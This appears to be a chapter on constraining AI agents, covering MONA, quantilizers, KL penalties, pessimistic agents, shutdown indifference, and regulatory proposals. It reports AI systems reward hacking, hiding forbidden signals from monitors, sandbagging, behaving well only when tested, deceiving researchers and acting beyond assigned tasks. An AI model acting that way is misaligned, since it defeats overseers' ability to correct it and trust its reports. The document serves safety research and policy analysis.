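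Some limits apply to the results of many actions together. In constrained reinforcement learning, outcomes have a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its return while keeping its average cost at or below a ceiling d. A common training method maximises

return − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ along the way. If the cost is above the ceiling, λ rises and the penalty gets stronger. If the cost is below it, λ falls.

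Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 on a fast route, with an average of 0.3 collisions per trip, and 6 on a slow route with no collisions. The designer limits the average to 0.1 collisions per trip. Training raises the penalty per collision, λ, to about 13.3, which makes the two routes equally good, since 10 − 13.3 × 0.3 is about 6. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route on one trip in three and earns an average reward of about 7.3. The robot still has collisions because the limit applies only to the average. A designer who wants no collisions has to close the fast route and accept a reward of 6.

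*IR³* (2026) proposes the same kind of multiplier for language models. It splits the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking, and the penalty grows whenever the hacking part exceeds a ceiling. Both parts are estimates, so the ceiling limits only the hacks included in the estimate.

Restrictions work less well for general-purpose agents. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the real world there are usually many ways to get the same result. If designers stop an agent from deleting files, for example, it may still be able to overwrite them. The restriction also has to hold against an agent looking for a way round it, and the network restrictions on OpenAI's agents did not hold.

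### A short horizon in a sealed room

In the earlier example of the box and the camera, an agent that planned only five steps ahead had no reason to cover the lens. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed around this idea, called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI counts only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator acts on anything it said, it has already received all the rewards it counts, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

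But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could get this wrong. One model of the world might predict that BoMAI's reward depends on what happens in the room, and another that it depends on some event outside. If both have fitted its experience so far, BoMAI might adopt the second and try to influence the outside world.

To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that need little computer memory. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events matter must simulate more of the world and so needs more memory than a correct model of the room. If that is true and the preference is strong enough, BoMAI will very probably reach a point after which it never plans with a dangerous model again. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. BoMAI needs the mentor less as it learns.

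The weak point is the assumption that every dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, the researchers found that among better-than-average agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. This fits the assumption but falls far short of showing that it is true. The safety theorem also does not cover BoMAI's early behaviour. The researchers argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door brings no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

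BoMAI's design also needs far more computation than any computer can provide. Even if engineers could approximate it, the agent could only give advice, not operate machinery or carry out a project over several weeks. It would be rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its advice was right. The researchers think people could correct this by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. They also consider the possibility that BoMAI threatens harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat such blackmail by doing nothing after leaving the room. Doing nothing is less of a safeguard against bad advice that the operator believes, because BoMAI's reward does not depend on what happens when someone follows the advice.

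### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Many useful tasks need actions that pay off later. The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at DeepMind, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), gets this foresight from an overseer instead of from the agent's later rewards. At each step, training favours the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Nothing that happens after the step affects how training treats the action.

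An ordinary agent can gain from an early action that makes a later reward easier to get, even if nobody understands how, but MONA prevents this by never passing the later reward back to the early action during training. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. In a MONA agent's diagram, no path leads from an action through a later state to the reward for that action. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

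Researchers tested MONA in three settings where ordinary training leads to hacks that take more than one step. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. With MONA and the same rewards, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

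In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers made the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference.

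The last setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that agents trained with ordinary PPO hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

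These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. If it watches what happens and approves whatever worked, its approval indirectly trains the agent on later rewards again. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a perfect calculation of what the intended policy would achieve, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced this calculation with a learned overseer. The best version still prevented hacking, but the agent did the task only 11.9% of the time. This small pilot used about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original, so more training might have helped.

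In theory, MONA need not make an agent perform worse. If the overseer could predict exactly how well the best policy would do after each action, MONA would find that policy. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do, the agent ends up at least as good as the expert. But an overseer who couldn't see why a brilliant move was good would not approve it, so a program trained this way would have been unlikely to learn AlphaGo's 37th move. Designers can let the agent look a few steps ahead during training instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for poor approval but also made hacking more likely.

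MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It also doesn't remove aims that a model has picked up elsewhere, because it only stops the training it is used in from rewarding multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it on today's systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most hacks.

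### Quantilizers

Designers can also keep an agent close to ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions a person might take by their expected proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q is 0.1). *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random apple is very likely to be fine, whereas someone who searches for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

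The quantilizer discards the rest of the distribution and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in its summary *New paper* (2015). If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. This limit holds however high a reward the action earns and whether or not anyone knows it is harmful.

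The bound gets much weaker when the agent makes many decisions. If it makes ten choices in a row, each with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the distribution of ordinary actions. The agent could instead apply the rule once to a whole plan, but that requires a reliable distribution over whole plans. The designer also has to find a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions and choose q, where a small q allows more harm and a large one makes the agent little better than the people it copies.

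Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose the proxy only ever overstates how good an action is, by an average of k for ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

its expected proxy reward − k/q

With k at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the deduction is at most 5. The deduction for plain imitation is 0.5, so the quantilizer has a better guarantee only if it raises the proxy reward by more than 4.5. If the proxy can also understate the value of actions without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

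Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained with PPO leaned until it fell over. In another, a car meant to reach a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on the true objective in all three. They did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two.

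### KL penalties

A KL penalty discourages departures from the base policy without forbidding them. As *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes, the best policy under such a penalty has a known formula. For a single decision it is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/b)

where π₀ is the base policy, r(a) is the reward for action a, and b is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

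Suppose a flaw in the reward gives a harmful action a reward of 10, while every other action has a reward of 0. The harmful action has a base probability of 0.001. With b at 1, its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, compared with 0.999 for everything else, so the agent chooses it about 96% of the time. With b at 5, its weight is only 0.0074. The last column of the table shows a separate case where a useful action has a base probability of 0.1 and a reward of 3.

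| Strength of penalty, b | Chance of the harmful action | Chance of the useful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 69% |
| 2 | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 17% |

A penalty strong enough to make the harmful action rare also prevents most of the improvement in the useful one. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the reward. If the flaw gave a reward of 100 instead of 10, an agent with b at 5 would take the harmful action almost every time, while a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would still take it at most 1% of the time.

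Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some strength of penalty always helps, but they did not show how to find it. Farquhar and colleagues add that the strength is hard to set when nobody can detect the hacking, and that distance from the base policy does not measure danger, because a harmless new idea and a harmful one can be equally far from it.

The base policy also has to be good. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds designed to test safety. Each world gave the agent a reward and kept a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two. A bonus for varied actions, which amounts to a KL penalty towards behaving at random, did not fix this. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and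 they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

### When the base policy is an imitation

For a language model, the base policy is usually a network that has learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this makes a KL penalty much less reliable. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the network gives it a probability of 0.001 because it has seen too little data to rule it out. If an agent always takes the action, its KL divergence from the person is infinite, but its divergence from the network is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so a limit of 10 would allow it.

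Their theorem shows that this problem can persist over an agent's whole lifetime. An ideal imitator must assign some probability to people behaving differently in new situations, and it gives more weight to simple possibilities, as AIXI does. "After the first event of this kind, do whatever maximises reward" is a fairly simple rule, so the imitator gives it some weight, and behaviour from before such an event can't be evidence against it. An agent can wait for the event and then switch to this rule, which adds a one-off amount to its KL divergence from the imitator and almost nothing afterwards. That amount depends on how complicated the rule and the event are to describe, but not on how long the agent acts after switching. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

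Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a student's replies sounded. Mixtral was the base policy and also played the student. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral in each conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, and further silence added little because Mixtral gave it a high probability once it had started.

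With a limit of 10, the agent still answered the student with silence, but less consistently. That limit lets an agent consistently do something that Mixtral would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers keep answering students with silence in even that share of real conversations. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the untrained Mixtral's teaching to this agent's in about 85% of comparisons. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a small average penalty per word is falsely reassuring.

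The only harm in this experiment was that the teacher was unhelpful. The experiment confirms that an agent can switch an imitator to simple behaviour with little penalty, but it doesn't show that taking control of one's reward would be simple enough to incur a similarly small penalty. The theorem also describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build.

Total variation distance, another common measure, has the same problem as KL divergence to a worse degree. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could take a catastrophic action 5% of the time even if the base policy would never take it. A limit on KL divergence rules out any action to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero.

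### Pessimism and asking for help

An agent can also assume the worst about anything it doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that ranks models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

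Suppose model A has a probability of 90%, model B 8% and model C 2%. A familiar action has a value of 0.7 in all three, while a new action has a value of 1 in A and C but 0 in B. An ordinary agent expects 0.92 from the new action and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.8 considers only A, so it also takes the new action. With β at 0.95, it considers both A and B. The new action's worst value is now 0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

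Such an agent would explore very little, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. It always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it deferring falls to zero.

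Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, up to a chosen level of complexity. A pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, and the designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof uses a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can be evidence against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account and either avoids the event or leaves the choice to the mentor.

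The probability that the theorem holds for a given event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the weight that the agent first gave to the true model of the world, and c is the weight of the imagined model relative to the true one. If c × w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would raise w and make this less extreme.

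The agent avoids causing anything new, even if it would be good. It would probably not try a new kind of medical treatment unless its mentor did so first. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. The larger problem is that nobody can run this agent in a complex world, because it would have to compare far too many models.

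Cohen and colleagues suggest fixing the KL penalty with the same idea. Their cautious imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the trusted person. If the person would never do something, the imitator very probably assigns it a probability of zero, and so does any agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator. When the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. This method also has no practical version yet.

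Cruder forms of pessimism are easier to use. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds one to best-of-n sampling by lowering the scores of answers for which the reward model's estimate is uncertain, so an unusual answer with a high initial score is less likely to be selected. The researchers tested this method on mathematics and reasoning problems. Unlike the theorem about new events, it depends on the uncertainty measure being high for unusual answers.

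### Side effects and the off switch

A reward usually covers only what the designers want the agent to do. They can penalise the agent for changes it can't undo, instead of listing everything it should leave alone. Suppose a robot can reach some dirt in two moves by breaking a vase, or in four by going round it. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.729. A penalty of more than 0.171 for breaking the vase makes the robot go round.

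To apply this generally, a program has to compare what the agent could still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. Comparing with the starting situation instead would give the agent a reason to stop people from changing things. If the penalty is too large, the best policy is to do nothing. Penalising only lost options also gives shutdown a very large penalty, because an agent that is off can't do anything. Turner proposed a version, called attainable utility preservation, that penalises gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. This discourages the agent from acquiring power, but also from acquiring useful tools.

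In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, which tests for side effects, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. The hidden score falls if the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. Four language models, including GPT-5-mini, lost between 6 and 10 points this way, out of a possible 45 or so. The researchers had neither mentioned the box nor penalised the models for getting it stuck. The result therefore shows that capable models cause side effects by default, but not whether a penalty would stop them.

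Indifference methods try to remove an agent's reason to resist being switched off. If the cleaning robot can expect a return of 10 from working and would receive a reward of exactly 10 at shutdown, it has no reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it. The shutdown reward has to change with the return the robot can expect from working. If that return falls to 6, a shutdown reward of 10 gives the robot a reason to get itself switched off.

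Another approach changes what the agent learns from interruptions. Q-learning updates its values using the best next action, so interruptions don't lower its estimates as long as the agent still gets enough experience of every action. A Sarsa agent, however, can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, just as it learned to keep away from the cliff.

An indifferent agent has no incentive to repair a broken switch, warn anyone about it, or avoid disabling it by accident while doing something else. It also has no incentive to guard against an accidental shutdown, so it may be less reliable.

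Good behaviour around a switch can be misleading too. In another grid world, Çağatan and Zhao tested whether language models would let themselves be interrupted. One version of Qwen3 scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square where interruptions happen for an object to collect. It walked onto the square and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked up the object.

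### Which limits do developers use?

Developers use restricted actions and KL penalties in practice, but a KL penalty is not always meant for safety. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers also use it to make training stable and efficient. That seems to be why DeepSeek used one for R1-Zero, because the penalty could not have kept the model close to a trusted policy. DeepSeek did limit R1's training on reward models to avoid reward hacking. According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers try to prevent hacking by fixing the reward whenever they notice a problem and by limiting optimisation, mainly through KL penalties and early stopping.

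DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on how strongly an agent optimises. Such a limit would weaken the agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones, and the company doesn't expect the gain in safety to justify that loss. The paper is more favourable to short horizons, which need not reduce performance on short tasks, and cites MONA as an example.

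OpenAI has tried training models to accept correction instead of limiting what they can do. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. It was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts.

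This sacrifices much less capability than a short horizon or a pessimistic planner, because the model can still act freely and plan ahead. But the training rewards good behaviour and the tests measure it, so a model that had learned to do whatever it thought a grader wanted could improve on both, as the o3 checkpoint's behaviour suggests. A limit on a model's actions doesn't depend on its motives in this way, provided the model can't get round the limit.

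## Should some of these agents not be built?

The limits developers use today give only partial protection, and the designs with the strongest guarantees, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, need far too much computation to run. Cohen came to think that governments should forbid some agents until somebody knows how to make them safe. He wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

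They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long horizon. Their main example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon. If people might one day withhold its reward, the agent has a reason to remove their control over the reward, provided Cohen's six assumptions hold. An agent with some other long-term goal has a similar reason if people might stop it from reaching that goal.

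In September 2024, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, that some of these agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that researchers don't know which ones or how to make them. He would relax the ban once they knew.

### Why passing a test proves little

To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers could give it a real opportunity, but then a dangerous agent might escape. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, such as a simulation that looks like the real world. An agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well, because its developers will release it only if it passes.

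Suppose one agent in ten would escape if it could, and a safe agent passes the test 99% of the time. If dangerous agents pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous from 10% to about 2%, and three independent passes lower it to about 0.1%. If dangerous agents recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones, the chance stays at 10% however many tests an agent passes.

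A long record of successful tests doesn't help either. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers, over several years, showing that a method works on the best agents of the day. They would be no evidence that the method works on the first agent able to recognise the test.

The late o3 checkpoint, which usually kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded, shows that an agent's good behaviour can depend on what it believes about the test. But this argument applies only to passes on behavioural tests. A failed test is still good evidence of a problem. Researchers can also look inside a network, as Anthropic did when it found signs of grader awareness that Claude Opus 4.8 had not written about. If such methods became reliable enough to reveal what an agent was planning, they could provide evidence that behavioural tests can't.

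### How would a regulator recognise one?

Cohen and colleagues would write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law and add a measure of capability. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce them. The law would ban any long-term planning agent built with at least those resources. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting so that regulators know who has such resources.

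Measuring resources does not rely on the agent's performance. An agent that could hide its intentions in a test might also hide its abilities, and the released version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes scored low on purpose.

The simplest measure is the number of calculations used in training. Cohen calls this crude and leaves the threshold open, suggesting ten to the power of twenty-something or perhaps thirty-something. Any system below the threshold would be exempt. Systems that purely imitate people would also be exempt, however capable, because he expects them to be only about as competent as the people they copy. For other countries, he suggests treaties with compliance checks, or restricting access to the necessary hardware.

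### Systems that predict but don't act

A ban would be easier to accept if people could get much of the benefit in another way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part of it would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

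P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate whether it was true. A language model that imitates text does not separate the two.

Besides helping scientists, the system could check what other agents propose to do. One example is the coding agent's plan to raise the limits at which safety equipment shuts down parts of an energy grid. Suppose the Scientist AI gives a probability of 95% to a theory under which the plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout, and 5% to a theory under which the chance is 30%. The weighted average is about 1.6%. If the operators block any action with a risk above 1%, they will block this one, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the more likely theory.

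Predictions can also affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so a system trained to make forecasts that come true could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

An obvious objection is that people will turn such a predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to predict the result of each available action, carry out the action with the best predicted result, and repeat. This program would be a decision-time planner with the predictor as its model. Developers have already made agents from predictors by training them on rewards, as DeepSeek did when it made R1-Zero from a model that predicted text. Cohen accepts that somebody might retrain an imitator towards a different goal and get superhuman ability at some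 task, because predicting people well may require abilities that people lack. Companies would also have a strong incentive to turn predictors into agents, since customers will often pay more for software that finishes a job than for software that gives advice.

A Scientist AI would therefore not remove the need for rules about agents. But following those rules would mean giving up less, because researchers could use its predictions and explanations without giving it control of anything.

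### The case for more learning from rewards

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want developers to build agents that learn from their own experience. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained mainly on human data is approaching its limits, because developers have used up most of the good text and imitation can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They expect future agents to learn over months or years and to pursue long-term goals. Cohen and colleagues would forbid building agents of this kind that are capable enough.

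Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure what actually happens, such as a student's exam results, the strength of a new material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A reward model, by contrast, usually scores an answer before anyone has tried it, so an agent trained on those scores can't learn that an idea is good if the raters underestimate it.

No single measurement captures what a person wants, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests using a neural network to combine many measurements into one reward, and adjusting the network based on people's feedback. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might at first depend on resting heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user then complained of exhaustion, the network could give less weight to steps. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount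 of learning from measurements.

Silver and Sutton think this would make some failures less likely. People could correct a flawed reward gradually as they saw its effects. In their example, signs of human concern would change the reward of a system that makes paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. An agent that keeps learning could also adapt to a fault or to people's dissatisfaction. Progress that depends on physical experiments would be slower, which would give society more time to respond. They don't claim that any of this guarantees safety, and they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

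Adjusting the reward is a good fix for the boat that circled in the lagoon, because OpenAI could see what was wrong and change it. It doesn't answer Cohen's argument, which is about agents that interfere with the correction. If a user's complaints lower the reward, an agent with a long horizon gains by preventing complaints, which it might do by helping the user or by manipulating them. An agent could manipulate measurements too. For example, a fitness assistant could improve its readings by getting a calmer person to wear the wristband.

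In MONA, an overseer judges each of the agent's actions in advance. This can block harmful plans, but Silver and Sutton want agents to stop relying on this kind of judgement.

### Could a ban work, and what would it cost?

Cohen's exemption for imitators already looks hard to apply. In 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got their abilities from imitating human text. Four months later, DeepSeek reported that training on rewards had made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics. A regulator would have to decide how much of this training turns an imitator into a planning agent.

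A threshold based on training computation is also a problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that existing policies, including US controls on chip exports and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, assume that capability comes mainly from scale. *Position* (2025) objects that this misses agents whose ability comes from computation they do while running, and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. In games, for example, the same KataGo network plays far better when it searches more. Training also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would let through more capable agents every year. Ataraxos, for example, beat the best Stratego player at a tiny fraction of an earlier project's computing cost.

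In favour of such thresholds, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that developers can estimate a model's training computation before they start and regulators can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold would not affect most developers. This makes computation a workable way to choose which projects to inspect, but being below the threshold doesn't mean a project is safe.

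Cohen admits that a ban would stop some harmless agents. Better research could narrow the ban, but he thinks it is too dangerous for governments to wait for that. The ban would mainly affect general-purpose agents that carry out long projects. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* argues that agents could be "a substantial boon" if their benefits exceed the cost of running them safely. The ban would not affect the plasma controllers, because they look ahead by only fractions of a second, and it presumably would not affect programs that only play board games.

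A ban on these agents would be difficult to enforce even with wide agreement. Inspectors would need to know what a data centre was training as well as how many chips it had, and a country that obeyed the ban would fear that its rivals were breaking it. If the US government also tried to stop researchers from publishing how to build such agents, it would probably have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

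### US proposals in late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills on the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. By their account, none would ban an agent for planning over a long horizon.

| Bill | Stage | Main requirements | Direct limits on capability growth |
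|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; federal safety standards | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Government approval before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | No |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the *Science* proposal. It would let a federal AI centre require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, and to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

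The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Its Democratic sponsor Sara Jacobs defended it by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September, unveiling a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

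SB 27, a California bill introduced in December, would control resources directly by capping the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research and development from April 2027. These developers would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors. A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws on developing AI models and could conflict with California's proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

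Companies have sometimes held models back themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In tests, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

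The tests were useful here because the model failed them. Cohen worries about a later model that would pass because it misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity. OpenAI also made its decision after building the model, while the *Science* proposal would stop a sufficiently capable planning agent before anyone trained it. This difference matters because an agent can do harm before release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did during an internal evaluation.
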